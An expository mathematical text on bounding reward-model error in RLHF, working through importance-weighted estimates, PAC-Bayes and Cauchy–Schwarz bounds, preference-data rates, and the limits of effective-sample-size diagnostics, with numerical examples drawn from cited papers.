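Here R̂ is the weighted estimate with capped weights, V(π) is the sample variance of the weighted losses, and C measures the complexity of the class. The method chooses the policy that minimises R̂ plus a multiple of √(V/n).

Developers who measure the variance don't need to know d2, and when the variance is small, the width shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n. But the full theorem has large constants. In the four-response example, with 1,000 policies, a cap of 40 and a sample variance equal to the true variance, the width is 0.99 for 10,000 responses and 0.16 for 100,000, compared with 0.21 and 0.061 for the union bound.

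Swaminathan and Joachims also require losses between −1 and 0. For the reward model's error, this means subtracting 1 from each loss, taking the weighted average and adding 1 to the result. A policy that gives every sampled response zero probability then has an estimated error of 1, whereas the plain estimate would be 0. In the example with ten policies and 100 responses, a policy whose favoured response is missing from the sample now has an estimated error of 0.44.

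The shift removes one source of flattering estimates but introduces another. If a policy's favoured response happens to appear twice in the sample, its shifted estimate is 0.12. With ten policies, the chance that at least one has its favoured response appear two or more times is about 95%. The developer will still choose a policy with a flattering estimate, now because the sample contains too many of its responses. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims) calls this problem propensity overfitting, in which the choice of policy exploits chance variation in the weights rather than in the losses, as ordinary overfitting does.

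Their example has k possible inputs and k possible outputs. The logging policy chooses outputs uniformly at random, and the loss is −2 when the output matches the input and −1 otherwise. The class contains every deterministic rule. If all the logged inputs are different, one of these rules reproduces every logged output. Its importance weight on each logged example is k, so its estimated loss is −k or lower, although no rule has a true loss below −2. Ordinary overfitting cannot move the estimate outside the range of the loss. If 2 is added to every loss, the rules that avoid every logged output have the lowest estimated loss, which is zero.

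The union bound is appropriately loose here. There are k^k rules, each with d2 = k. When k is 1,000, Λ is about 6,900, and the square-root term stays above 1 until the log contains about 14 million entries.

Learning from logged data selects a policy for low loss, whereas RLHF trains the policy for high r̂, which may increase the reward model's error on that policy's responses. A uniform bound holds under either kind of selection, so the same mathematics applies. However, penalising only the bound's width would not discourage the policy from producing overrated responses that are common in the training data.

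### Classes of realistic size

A class of a million reward models is tiny by the standards of neural networks. Developers often fine-tune by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters called an adapter. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such work trains between 10,000 and 10 million parameters, and that LoRA trains at least 3 million on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

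An adapter with ten million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 160 million possible settings, so log|R| is about 1.1 × 10⁸. With d2 = 17.2, the square-root term drops below 1 only after 3.8 billion labelled responses. The main obstacle is the size of R rather than the importance weights, because even with no distribution shift Hoeffding's inequality would require about 55 million labelled responses, whereas Gao and colleagues labelled 100,000 comparisons.

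A much smaller class can still contain a good policy. Morris and colleagues devised TinyLoRA, an adapter in which a few trained numbers multiply fixed random matrices. Training 13 parameters, which occupy 26 bytes, raised the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. For this class, log|Π| is only 144. If the reward model were fixed and every policy in the class had importance weights within the limits of the example, 100,000 labelled responses would give a width of 0.26.

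It is less clear whether a reward model could be so small. The 91% came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. Supervised training on worked solutions reached 83% with the same 13 parameters, and Morris and colleagues report that it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that supervised training has to learn every detail of a solution, relevant or not, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. A preference label also carries at most one bit, so by this reasoning a small reward model might do well. However, their experiments were on mathematical reasoning, so the question remains open.

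### Covering numbers and Rademacher complexity

Many parameter settings give nearly the same function, so counting them all overstates the size of a class. The covering number at tolerance ε is instead the size of the smallest list of functions such that every reward model in the class is within ε of some member of the list on every input. A union bound over this list extends to the whole class, loosening the bound only slightly. If the loss is |r̂ − r|, replacing a reward model with its neighbour on the list changes the true error by at most ε and the weighted estimate by at most ε times the average weight. Cortes and colleagues note that covering numbers extend their Theorem 2 to infinite classes in this way, and Swaminathan and Joachims use a covering number for C. Policies are harder to cover, because a small change in a response's probability can greatly change its weight when the reference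 policy rarely produces it.

The logarithm of a covering number still tends to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. If each of ten million parameters had just ten settings that mattered, the logarithm would be 2.3 × 10⁷.

Cortes and colleagues also give a bound in terms of the pseudo-dimension p, a measure of how many inputs a class can handle independently of one another. More exactly, p is the largest number of inputs for which one can set thresholds so that the class produces every combination of values above and below them. Multiplying all the losses by the same positive weight function only rescales the thresholds, so p does not change. This argument depends on there being one weight function, and it breaks down when the policy varies. The bound's width is

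2^(5/4) · √d2 · [(p log(2en/p) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8),

which for p = 10 and 10,000 responses in the example is 1.7. It does not require a finite M, but it is uninformative here even for a class far simpler than a neural network.

Rademacher complexity measures instead how well a class can fit noise on the actual sample. Assign each response a random sign s_i, either +1 or −1, and find the reward model that maximises

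(1/n) Σ s_i w(x_i, y_i) L(x_i, y_i).

The complexity of the weighted losses is the average of this maximum over samples and signs. The expected worst gap between true error and estimate is at most twice this complexity, and a further term covers the chance of an unlucky sample. For a finite class with bounded weights and large n, the complexity is at most of order √(d2 · log|R| / n), similar to the union bound. It can be much smaller when the candidates resemble one another. Ackermann and colleagues use this measure in their bound for a reweighted reward model.

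The Rademacher bound is trivial for a sufficiently flexible class. If the class can produce any pattern of losses of 0 and 1 on the sample, the maximum comes from a loss of 1 wherever the random sign is positive and 0 elsewhere. This maximum is the sum of about half the weights, divided by n, and it averages one half. The bound doubles that average to 1, the whole range of the loss, for any sample size. Large networks are often close to this case, and Zhu and colleagues describe Rademacher bounds for modern language models as often trivial for that reason.

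### PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound applies the same penalty to every candidate, but the penalties can differ. Suppose a developer assigns the candidates probabilities μ(θ) in advance, where θ stands for a policy and reward model together, and allows candidate θ a failure probability of δμ(θ). The failure probabilities still sum to δ, and the penalty for θ becomes log(1/μ(θ)), which is small for candidates to which the developer assigned high probability. PAC-Bayes theory generalises this to a data-dependent distribution ν over candidates (the posterior), for which the penalty becomes KL(ν‖μ), the KL divergence of ν from the prior μ.

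A version for weighted errors follows from the inequality that removed M from the fixed-policy bound. Write g(θ) for the amount by which the true error exceeds the weighted estimate. For each θ and any λ > 0,

E[exp(nλ g(θ) − nλ² d2(θ) / 2)] ≤ 1.

Since μ does not depend on the data, averaging over θ drawn from μ leaves the expectation at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the μ-average of the exponential is therefore below 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The remaining ingredient is the change-of-measure inequality, which holds for any function f and every ν at once:

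E_ν[f] ≤ KL(ν‖μ) + log E_μ[e^f].

Taking f to be the exponent above and rearranging gives

E_ν[g] ≤ λ E_ν[d2] / 2 + (KL(ν‖μ) + log(1/δ)) / (nλ)

for every ν and a λ chosen in advance. If μ is uniform over Π × R and ν puts all its probability on one pair, the divergence is log|Π| + log|R|. When all the pairs share the same d2, the best λ gives √(2 · d2 · Λ / n), so PAC-Bayes recovers the 0.29 of the union bound. It improves on that figure only when the prior favours the right candidates or the posterior spreads over many good ones.

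*Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025) studies guarantees of this kind for importance-sampling estimates of a policy's reward. Because the weights are linear in the policy, an average over policies also describes a single policy that can be deployed, one that draws a member from ν and responds as that member would. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) uses this to turn bounds on averages into bounds on one policy, and notes that softmax policies can take the required form.

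Zhu and colleagues show that a PAC-Bayes bound can be informative for a language model with 4 billion parameters. Their prior gives more weight to shorter descriptions, so a change to the model that takes C bits to store adds about C log 2 to the bound's complexity term. They trained a large adapter by reinforcement learning, used its outputs to train a TinyLoRA adapter, and rounded the small adapter's parameters to five levels. The bound still holds because its complexity term depends only on the final adapter, however much capacity was used to find it. Each policy generates its own responses, so different policies share no common sample of text. Zhu and colleagues address this by treating each response as a fixed function of the prompt, the policy and random noise, with the noise drawn independently of the policy.

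In four domains, including mathematics and programming, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the small adapter's measured accuracy. An ordinary LoRA adapter on the same model gave a vacuous bound. The training sets contained between about 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts, and a program checked every answer, so there was no reward-model error. In three of the domains, the penalty for having a limited number of prompts was 7 to 8 points, which implies a complexity term of roughly 5,000. Even if a reward model could be compressed as far, the importance weights in the example mean that reducing the square-root term to 1 would take about 170,000 labelled responses, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 17 million.

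### What the charge for checkpoints pays for

Tang and colleagues apply PAC-Bayes to RLHF itself. They evaluate a policy on m prompts, sample K responses to each, and average the reward model's scores minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy. Their Theorem 2 limits the difference between this average and the corresponding objective under the true reward. The part due to sampling is

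(1 + 2βτ) · [√((KL(ν‖μ) + log(8/δ)) / (2m)) + √((KL(ν‖μ) + log(8/δ)) / (2mK))],

where β is the strength of the penalty and τ is the limit at which the developers clip its logarithmic ratio. Two further terms cover the effect of clipping and the error of the reward model under the new policy.

In Tang and colleagues' Corollary 1, the divergence is log|Π| when the developer selects one checkpoint from a finite list with a uniform prior. With m = 10,000, K = 4, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling part is 0.048 for a single policy and 0.073 for one chosen from 1,000, so the choice adds little. Tang and colleagues also derive the divergence for policies trained by stochastic gradient descent, using a local approximation in which the parameters late in training are normally distributed around an optimum. That expression sums contributions from every trained parameter, so it could easily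 be very large for a large model.

The candidate policies and the prior must be independent of the evaluation sample. Checkpoints from a run on other prompts meet this condition. Developers violate it if they train a checkpoint on the evaluation prompts, or train it further after seeing its evaluation scores.

In the weighted bound, log|Π| increases the number of labelled responses needed to judge the reward model's error, whereas in Tang and colleagues' theorem it increases the number of evaluation prompts and sampled responses, which the reward model scores automatically. With a million prompts in place of 10,000, the sampling part would fall from 0.073 to 0.007 without any new preference labels. In the four-response example, the developers would then know the policy's average r̂ score almost exactly, but it would still exceed the true average by 0.282. The theorem accounts for that discrepancy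 in its reward-shift term, which more evaluation prompts would not reduce.

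## Bounding the policy's error by the training error

The reward-shift term in Tang and colleagues' theorem depends only on the reward model's squared error on the training distribution and on how far the policy's distribution is from that distribution. The underlying bound uses importance weights only in its proof, so it holds for all policies simultaneously, regardless of how the developers chose the policy.

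### The Cauchy–Schwarz step

Write u for the overestimate r̂ − r, which is negative where the reward model underrates a response. By the reweighting identity, the average of u under P equals the average of wu under Q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

|E_P[u]| = |E_Q[wu]| ≤ √E_Q[w²] · √E_Q[u²] = √d2 · √E_Q[u²].

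This is Tang and colleagues' Lemma 5. They call √d2 the coverage coefficient, and it is the largest factor by which a change of policy can multiply the root mean squared error under Q. In the four-response example, the coefficient is 4.15 and the root mean squared error under Q is 0.0727, so the bound is 0.30. The true gap is 0.282.

The bound is nearly tight here because the weights and the errors are both large on response 4, and Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when u is proportional to w. Response 4 contributes 16 of the 17.2 in the second moment and 0.0036 of the 0.0053 in the squared error. If the reward model had the same squared error but all of it came from overrating response 1 by 0.087, the bound would still be 0.30. The true gap would be only 0.009, because the new policy produces response 1 a tenth of the time.

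No tighter bound is possible from these two numbers alone. For any reward model that never underrates a response, the gap equals the bound under the policy that multiplies each response's probability under Q by its overestimate and rescales the results to sum to 1, because this policy's weights are proportional to u. In the example, this policy would raise the probability of response 4 from 1% to 15%, and both the gap and the bound would be 0.135. If much of the variation in r̂ comes from overestimates, RLHF will tend to produce the largest weights where the errors are largest, and the bound should be fairly tight. If r̂ varies mostly because the responses really differ in quality, the bound could be very loose.

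### The other two errors

Tang and colleagues' Lemma 1 introduces two intermediate quantities between the measured objective, which has a clipped penalty, and the true objective. The first is the clipped objective with unlimited samples, and the second replaces its clipped penalty with the exact one. The total error is then at most the sum of a sampling error, a KL-clipping error and a reward-shift error. The reward-shift error is the difference between two objectives with the same exact penalty, so the penalty cancels and leaves E_P[u].

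Their Theorem 1 adds up the three bounds for a policy fixed in advance. Let ℓ be the log ratio log(π/π₀) and ℓ_τ its value after clipping to between −τ and τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is at most a sampling term plus

√d2 · √E_Q[u²] + β · E_P[|ℓ − ℓ_τ|].

The sampling term is the same as in Theorem 2, except that log(4/δ) replaces KL(ν‖μ) + log(8/δ). With the same settings as before, including β = 0.05 and τ = 10, it is 0.044. The clipping term is zero because the largest log ratio is only 3.7. Lowering τ to 2 would reduce the sampling term to 0.027 but add a clipping term of 0.034, which more evaluation data would not remove. In either case, the reward-shift term is 0.30, several times larger than the other two combined.

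### Separating prompts from responses

The coverage coefficient combines the change in prompts with the change in responses. Tang and colleagues' Lemma 6 separates them:

√d2 ≤ C_prompt · C_policy.

C_prompt is the root mean square of the prompt ratio ρ_P(x)/ρ_Q(x) over the labelling set. C_policy is the largest value, over all prompts, of the root mean square of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x).

When coding prompts rise from 10% to 40%, as in the earlier example, the square of C_prompt is 0.1 · 4² + 0.9 · 0.67² = 2.0. If the policy's own second moment, C_policy², is 17.2 on every prompt, then C_prompt · C_policy = √(2.0 · 17.2) = 5.9, and the bound on the gap rises from 0.30 to 0.43. Labelling more coding prompts would lower C_prompt, but lowering C_policy requires labels on newer responses or a policy that stays closer to the reference.

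The product is only an upper bound, because C_policy is set by the worst prompt. If the policy has changed only on the non-coding prompts, which have become rarer, the true coverage coefficient is 2.9, half the product. In principle, a drastic change in the policy on one rare prompt could make C_policy enormous with almost no effect on d2.

### Comparison with the weighted estimate

Suppose again that a gold model supplies the true reward for 10,000 held-out responses from the reference policy. The squared errors lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.0053. With every weight equal to 1, the inequality that removed M from the fixed-policy bound gives a root mean squared error under Q below 0.086 with 95% confidence. Multiplying by 4.15 gives a limit of 0.36 on the gap. The table compares this limit with the one from the weighted estimate and Theorem 1 of Cortes and colleagues, assuming each estimate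 equals its expected value.

| Case | Limit from weighted estimate | Limit from Cauchy–Schwarz |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| One of 1,000 policies, chosen with the same data | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| One policy, same squared error but all on response 1 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The second limit has no log|Π| term because developers estimate only the squared error under Q, which does not involve the policy. Training can therefore search any number of policies for the reward model's worst errors without raising the limit. A log|R| term is still necessary if developers fit the reward model to the same labels they use to estimate the error.

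The weighted estimate, however, measures the error where the policy goes, so it can show when a reward model's mistakes are harmless to a particular policy, as in the last row. It also improves with more data, whereas the factor √d2 in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound stays the same. At a KL divergence of 10, d2 is at least 22,000 and the coverage coefficient at least 148. With rewards between 0 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is then below 1, the largest possible error, only if the root mean squared error under Q is below 0.007. If d2 were exactly 22,000, the weighted estimate would need about 13 million scored responses to reach a width of 0.1. Scoring that many would be expensive, but it could give a useful bound even when the reward model is inaccurate.

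### What preference data reveal about reward error

The argument so far assumes that we know the squared error under Q. Without a gold model, we have to bound that error using pairwise choices.

Choices cannot reveal a constant added to every score for a prompt, so the bound has to do without it. For each prompt, subtract from u its average over the reference policy's responses, and call the remainder v. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, make the same subtraction. It does not affect the policy trained on r̂, because a constant added to every response favours none of them. If both policies work on the same prompts, the amount by which the reward model overestimates the new policy's improvement is E_Q[(w − 1)v], and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

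E_P[u] − E_Q[u] ≤ √(d2 − 1) · √E_Q[v²].

In the example the right side is 4.03 × 0.061 = 0.247, and the true value is 0.243.

Let D be the mean squared error in the reward model's estimate of the difference in reward between two independent responses from the reference policy to the same prompt. Since v averages zero for each prompt, D = 2 · E_Q[v²], and the overestimate of the improvement is at most √((d2 − 1)D/2). Here d2 is still the value for single responses, 17.2, not the value for pairs, 296.

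The logistic loss controls D. Suppose the true rewards of two responses differ by a and the reward model's scores differ by b. The expected loss on the pair exceeds its minimum by exactly

½ σ′(t) (b − a)²

for some t between a and b, where σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 at zero and falls towards zero on both sides. If neither the true rewards nor the scores of two responses to one prompt ever differ by more than s, the slope is at least

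κ = 1 / (2 + e^s + e^(−s)).

Therefore D ≤ 2ε/κ, where ε is the average excess loss over pairs from the reference policy, and the improvement is overestimated by at most √((d2 − 1)ε/κ).

If all four true rewards in the example are equal and s = 1, the excess loss is 0.0009 and the bound is 0.28. So a reward model whose preference loss is within 0.001 of the best possible can still overestimate the policy's improvement by 0.243.

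Developers cannot measure ε with a held-out test, because the test loss also includes the unavoidable randomness of the labels, which contributes 0.693 here. Two independent labels on each pair would help. Let p be the predicted probability that the first response wins, and let z₁ and z₂ be the two labels (1 if it wins, 0 if it loses). The average of (p − z₁)(p − z₂) is then an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error in p. But that error is only about 0.0005 in the example, and distinguishing it from zero would take several hundred thousand pairs with two labels each. Theorists instead bound ε or D by working out how quickly a fitted reward model approaches the truth.

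### The rate for maximum likelihood

Minimising the logistic loss is the same as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward model that gives the observed choices the highest probability. Suppose that the set R of candidates is finite and contains the true reward. For each candidate, take the ratio of the probability it gives to the observed choices to the probability the true reward gives them. For a single pair, the expected square root of this ratio is 1 − h²/2, where h² is the average squared Hellinger distance between the candidate's predictions and the true preference probabilities:

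h² = E[(√p̂ − √p)² + (√(1 − p̂) − √(1 − p))²].

For n independent pairs the expected square root is (1 − h²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nh²/2). By Markov's inequality and a union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ no candidate's square root exceeds (|R|/δ) · e^(−nh²/2). The fitted reward model's ratio is at least 1, since it explains the choices at least as well as the true reward does. Its h² is therefore at most 2 log(|R|/δ)/n. The squared Hellinger distance on a pair is at least (2/π²)κ(b − a)², where π is the number 3.14, so

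D ≤ π² · log(|R|/δ) / (κn).

Wu and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, log(|R|/δ)/n, for rewards between 0 and 1. In the proof, they divide by the slope of σ where they should divide by its square, so you can rely on the order of the bound but not on the printed constant.

With a million candidates, 100,000 pairs, s = 1 and δ = 0.05, D is at most 0.0084. The reward model therefore overestimates the improvement by at most 0.26 for every policy with a d2 of at most 17.2 on the same prompts.

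This result depends on the error in D shrinking like 1/n. A general-purpose uniform convergence argument gives only 1/√n. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), the excess loss over the best reward model in the class is at most, up to a normalising constant, four times a Rademacher complexity plus

6 · log(1 + e^(2B)) · √(log(2/δ) / n),

where B limits the absolute value of the scores. With B = 0.5, 100,000 pairs and a normalising constant of 1, the last term alone is 0.048. Getting it down to 0.0009 would take about 265 million pairs. Maximum likelihood does better when the class contains the true reward, because a candidate close to the truth predicts nearly the same probabilities on every pair. The difference between their losses then varies little from sample to sample.

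### The cost of a wide reward range

The slope κ shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows. The next table gives the number of pairs needed to limit the overestimate of the improvement to 0.26 and to 26% of the reward range, again with a million candidates and a d2 of 17.2.

| Largest reward difference, s | Chance that the better response wins | Smallest slope, κ | Pairs for a limit of 0.26 | Pairs for a limit of 26% of s |
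|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 440,000 | 49,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 3.0 million | 120,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 440 million | 4.4 million |

When one response's reward is 10 higher than the other's, labellers choose the lower-reward response about once in 22,000 comparisons. Distinguishing a gap of 10 from a gap of 9 therefore requires estimating the frequency of a rare event. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) notes that the exponential factor also appears in the inverse Fisher information, a standard measure of how little one observation reveals about a parameter, so the factor does not come only from a crude proof. However, the bound applies the smallest slope to every pair, which is pessimistic if most pairs have similar rewards. The last column is also less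 alarming than it may seem, since a moderate spread of rewards makes the labels more informative relative to the range.

Sriraman and Block also question whether squared error is the right assumption. They argue that if people only ever compare responses, it is unclear that a numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. The numbers do have a meaning if the Bradley–Terry model is true, because a lead of 3 then produces a different rate of disagreement among labellers than a lead of 1. As an alternative, they use the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order, with ties counting half. This share does not depend on the scale of the scores, and they use it to bound a policy's win rate. But they also show that a small share of misordered pairs does not guarantee a small loss of expected true reward, so it cannot replace squared error in the bounds above. According to *Data-dependent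 Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), later methods for training with fresh preference labels make a similar change, and avoid the exponential factor by measuring performance in preferences instead of rewards.

### Replacing the count of reward models

The finite class is the weakest part of this argument in practice. For an adapter with ten million 16-bit parameters, the number of pairs in the first row of the table rises from 100,000 to about 660 billion. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces |R| with a bracketing number, the number of narrow bands of preference probabilities needed to enclose every reward model in the class. For rewards that are linear in d features, the logarithm of the bracketing number grows roughly in proportion to d.

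Other bounds concern the reward model's parameters. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) uses the curvature of the logistic loss to bound the distance between the fitted and true parameters of a linear reward. Its extension to nonlinear rewards has a constant term that does not shrink with more data. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that term, so its bound tends to zero as the number of pairs grows.

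The constant came from the second derivatives of the reward function. In the proof these are multiplied by label noise that averages zero, but the earlier analysis bounded the product by its largest possible size. Chen and colleagues show that most of it averages out and that the rest shrinks with the parameter error. For linear rewards, with their regularisation parameter set to zero, the root mean squared error in reward differences over the dataset is at most

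(1/κ) · √((d + 2√(d log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ)) / n).

Their second theorem replaces the unknown true parameters with the learned ones, which makes the bound easier to compute.

In Chen and colleagues' bound, the number of parameters d replaces log|R|, although they describe their analysis as free of restrictions on the complexity of the reward class. With 100,000 pairs and s = 1, the formula gives 0.18 for 84 parameters and more than 50 for ten million parameters, even though no two rewards differ by more than 1. For nonlinear rewards, the theorem also requires smooth reward functions, a limit on the size of the parameters and a large enough dataset.

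The most demanding condition concerns α, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the gradients of the reward differences. α is positive only if every change to the parameters alters the predicted difference on some pair in the dataset. If α is zero, the bound is void. This happens whenever the reward model has more parameters than the dataset has pairs. It also happens if the network ends with a trainable constant, since that constant cancels from every difference. Ordinary LoRA adapters make α zero too, because they multiply two trained matrices, and doubling one while halving the other changes the parameters without changing any reward.

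The condition is more useful as a guide to collecting data. In a simulated running task, Chen and colleagues fitted an 84-parameter reward network with no final constant to 100 comparisons, and it predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised this to 77%, and adding 50 chosen to increase α raised it to 96%. This was one small task with noise-free rewards available for checking, so it provides little evidence about language models.

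The maximum likelihood rate and both of their theorems also assume that the class contains the true reward. If it does not, some squared error remains even as more data bring the fitted reward model closer to the best member of the class under Q. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* finds that, for linear rewards, RLHF retains an extra error proportional to the mismatch between the true reward and its best linear fit. The coverage coefficient then multiplies the remaining error. In the example, a remaining root mean squared error of 0.05 under Q would leave a bound of 0.21 on the gap, even with unlimited preference data.

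## Very large weights: clipping, flattening and normalising

The largest weight in the four-response example is 40, which is small for text, where the ratios of several hundred tokens multiply.

Suppose that log w has a normal distribution with variance s². This is a reasonable approximation when log w is the sum of many small and roughly independent contributions, one from each token. The weights must average 1 under Q, so the mean of log w has to be −s²/2 under Q, and it is then s²/2 under P. It follows that

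KL(P‖Q) = s²/2 and d2 = exp(s²),

so d2 is the square of exp(KL), and there is no maximum weight. The next table applies these formulas to responses of 200 tokens, for which s² is 200 times the variance of a single token's log ratio.

| Standard deviation per token | KL(P‖Q) | exp(KL) | d2, single responses | d2, pairs | Share of P that 10,000 responses miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 | 1% |
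| 0.2 | 4 | 55 | 3,000 | 8.9 million | 19% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 8,100 | 66 million | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 70% |
| 0.316 | 10 | 22,000 | 490 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 77% |

If the new policy typically changes each token's probability by about 10%, d2 is lower than in the four-response example. If the typical change is about 30%, d2 is 66 million. At a KL divergence of 10, the coverage coefficient is 22,000, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is informative only if the reward model's root mean squared error under Q is below 0.00005.

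Real tokens are not independent. A policy with a stylistic habit shifts many tokens in the same direction, which makes the variance of the sum larger than the table assumes. Real weights do have a maximum, but if each token's log ratio can reach 0.2, M for 200 tokens is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, even in the table's first row. Bounds that contain M are therefore useless for long responses unless the optimisation method limits the ratio, as best-of-n selection does.

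### Bounds without a maximum weight

For a loss between 0 and 1, the earlier upper limit that does not contain M still applies. With δ = 0.05, a width of 0.1 requires 4,400 responses in the first row of the table and 39 billion in the third.

The signed overestimate r̂ − r can be negative, so that limit does not cover it. Metelli and colleagues prove a bound for any function whose absolute value is at most 1, using Cantelli's inequality, which requires only a finite variance. The width is

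√((1 − δ) · d2 / (δn)),

or 0.18 for 10,000 responses in the four-response example. The failure probability δ now appears directly instead of through its logarithm, which makes a union bound expensive. Covering 1,000 policies means dividing δ by 1,000, and the width rises to 5.9.

For infinite classes of reward models, Theorem 3 of Cortes and colleagues gives a bound that uses the pseudo-dimension. Its width shrinks like n^(−3/8), so halving it takes 6.3 times as much data instead of four times. With a pseudo-dimension of 10 and the d2 of 7.4 in the first row, a width of 0.1 takes about 11 million responses. They mention that a more precise version of the theorem converges faster but is harder to read.

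Whether d2 is finite can depend on fine details of the two distributions. If P and Q are bell curves with standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, d2 is finite only when σ_Q is more than about 0.71 times σ_P. Cortes and colleagues trained a simple classifier on weighted data and found that it learned fairly quickly when σ_Q was 0.75 times σ_P, but when σ_Q was 0.3 times σ_P, its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points.

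They also describe a case that looks easy, in which both curves have the same centre but σ_Q is 1 and σ_P is 10. The most extreme of n points from Q lies about √(2 log n) from the centre, and its weight is of order n^0.99, so a few points dominate the estimate. With 10,000 points, the most extreme is about 4.3 from the centre, and two-thirds of P's probability lies further out.

When the curves have equal width and different centres, log w has exactly the normal distribution assumed in the table. Cortes and colleagues point out that if the centres are far enough apart relative to the sample size, every weight in the sample is negligible. The estimated probabilities of an event and its complement are then both close to zero.

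### Why the KL divergence sets the sample size

An estimate can be accurate even when d2 is huge. For example, the earlier response with probability 10⁻¹² under Q and 0.01 under P adds 100 million to d2, but a sample that misses it understates the error by at most 0.01. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the sample size needed is closer to exp(KL) than to d2.

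The average of log w under P is the KL divergence, L. If log w is rarely far from this average, nearly all of P falls on responses whose weight is roughly e^L. The reference policy produces such responses about once in e^L attempts, so a sample much smaller than e^L will contain almost none of them.

Their Theorem 1.1 makes this precise. If n = e^(L+t) for some t ≥ 0, the expected absolute error of the weighted estimate of E_P[f] is at most

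√E_P[f²] · (e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2)).

If instead n = e^(L−t), then for any ε between 0 and 1 the average weight in the sample reaches 1 − ε with probability at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − ε).

The second half of the theorem concerns a reward model whose loss is 1 everywhere, so its estimated error is the average weight. Below the threshold, this estimate is usually too low. A large variance alone would not imply this, because a high-variance estimate can be accurate most of the time and badly wrong occasionally.

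The threshold is exact only on a logarithmic scale. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the theorem is more precise than the rule of exp(KL) samples, because its error terms depend on the spread of log w. In the third row of the table, exp(KL) is 8,100, but log w has a standard deviation of 4.2, so a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the weight by about 70.

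The last column of the table shows the effect of this spread. It gives the probability that a response from the new policy has a higher weight than all but one in 10,000 reference responses. In the third row this probability is 70%. It falls to 30% if the cutoff is one in a million and to 9% if it is one in 100 million, so 8,100 responses are far too few for an accurate estimate, though a rough one needs fewer than 66 million.

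*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between exp(KL) and d2 can be arbitrarily large, and that the estimate can have infinite mean squared error even when the KL divergence is finite. It also derives a guaranteed rate of only n^(−1/4) from the first error term. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds, so their theorem is more useful for ruling out sample sizes than for certifying an estimate.

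### How effective sample size can mislead

Developers cannot check the sample size against d2 or the KL divergence unless they know those quantities. A common substitute is to estimate the effective sample size, n/d2, from the weights in the sample:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) reconstructs the derivation of this formula, which goes back to a 1992 technical report. The formula is meant to approximate the number of samples from P that would give an estimate as accurate as the weighted one. The derivation uses two Taylor approximations and leaves out both the bias of the weighted estimate and a remainder that depends on the loss. The result is never below 1, even when the weighted estimate has infinite variance, and it does not depend on where the reward model makes its errors.

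In the four-response example, 100 responses have a true effective sample size of 5.8. The formula gives this value for a typical sample that contains response 4 once. A typical sample that misses response 4 has no weight above 3.3, and the formula gives 30. The diagnostic therefore looks about five times better when the sample lacks the response that causes almost all of the error. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version based on the KL divergence of the normalised weights from equal weights, but this also rises when response 4 is missing, from 19 to 46.

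In a simulation by Elvira and colleagues with two bell curves of equal width, the formula overestimated the true effective sample size whenever the centres differed, and the error grew as the centres moved apart. When the widths differed, the formula sometimes gave an underestimate. Even when the effective sample size is as high as possible, a sample can miss rare failures. If P and Q are identical, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is n, but a reward model that fails on one response in a million will still show no errors in most samples of 10,000.

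The sample variance of the weighted losses is no more reliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, which doesn't depend on P or Q, at which this variance will probably be below the tolerance. Their example is sequences of 100 coin flips, which are like 100-token responses with a two-token vocabulary. The probability of heads is 0.5 under Q and 0.7 under P, so exp(KL) is about 3,700 and d2 is 2.8 million. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, although the real error was often much larger.

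They suggest tracking the heaviest response's share of the total weight, averaged over many simulated samples, and trusting the estimate only when this share is below a threshold such as 0.01. This suits RLHF because the simulated samples need no labels. In the four-response example, the average share is about 0.24 for samples of 100 and falls to 0.01 for samples of about 4,000.

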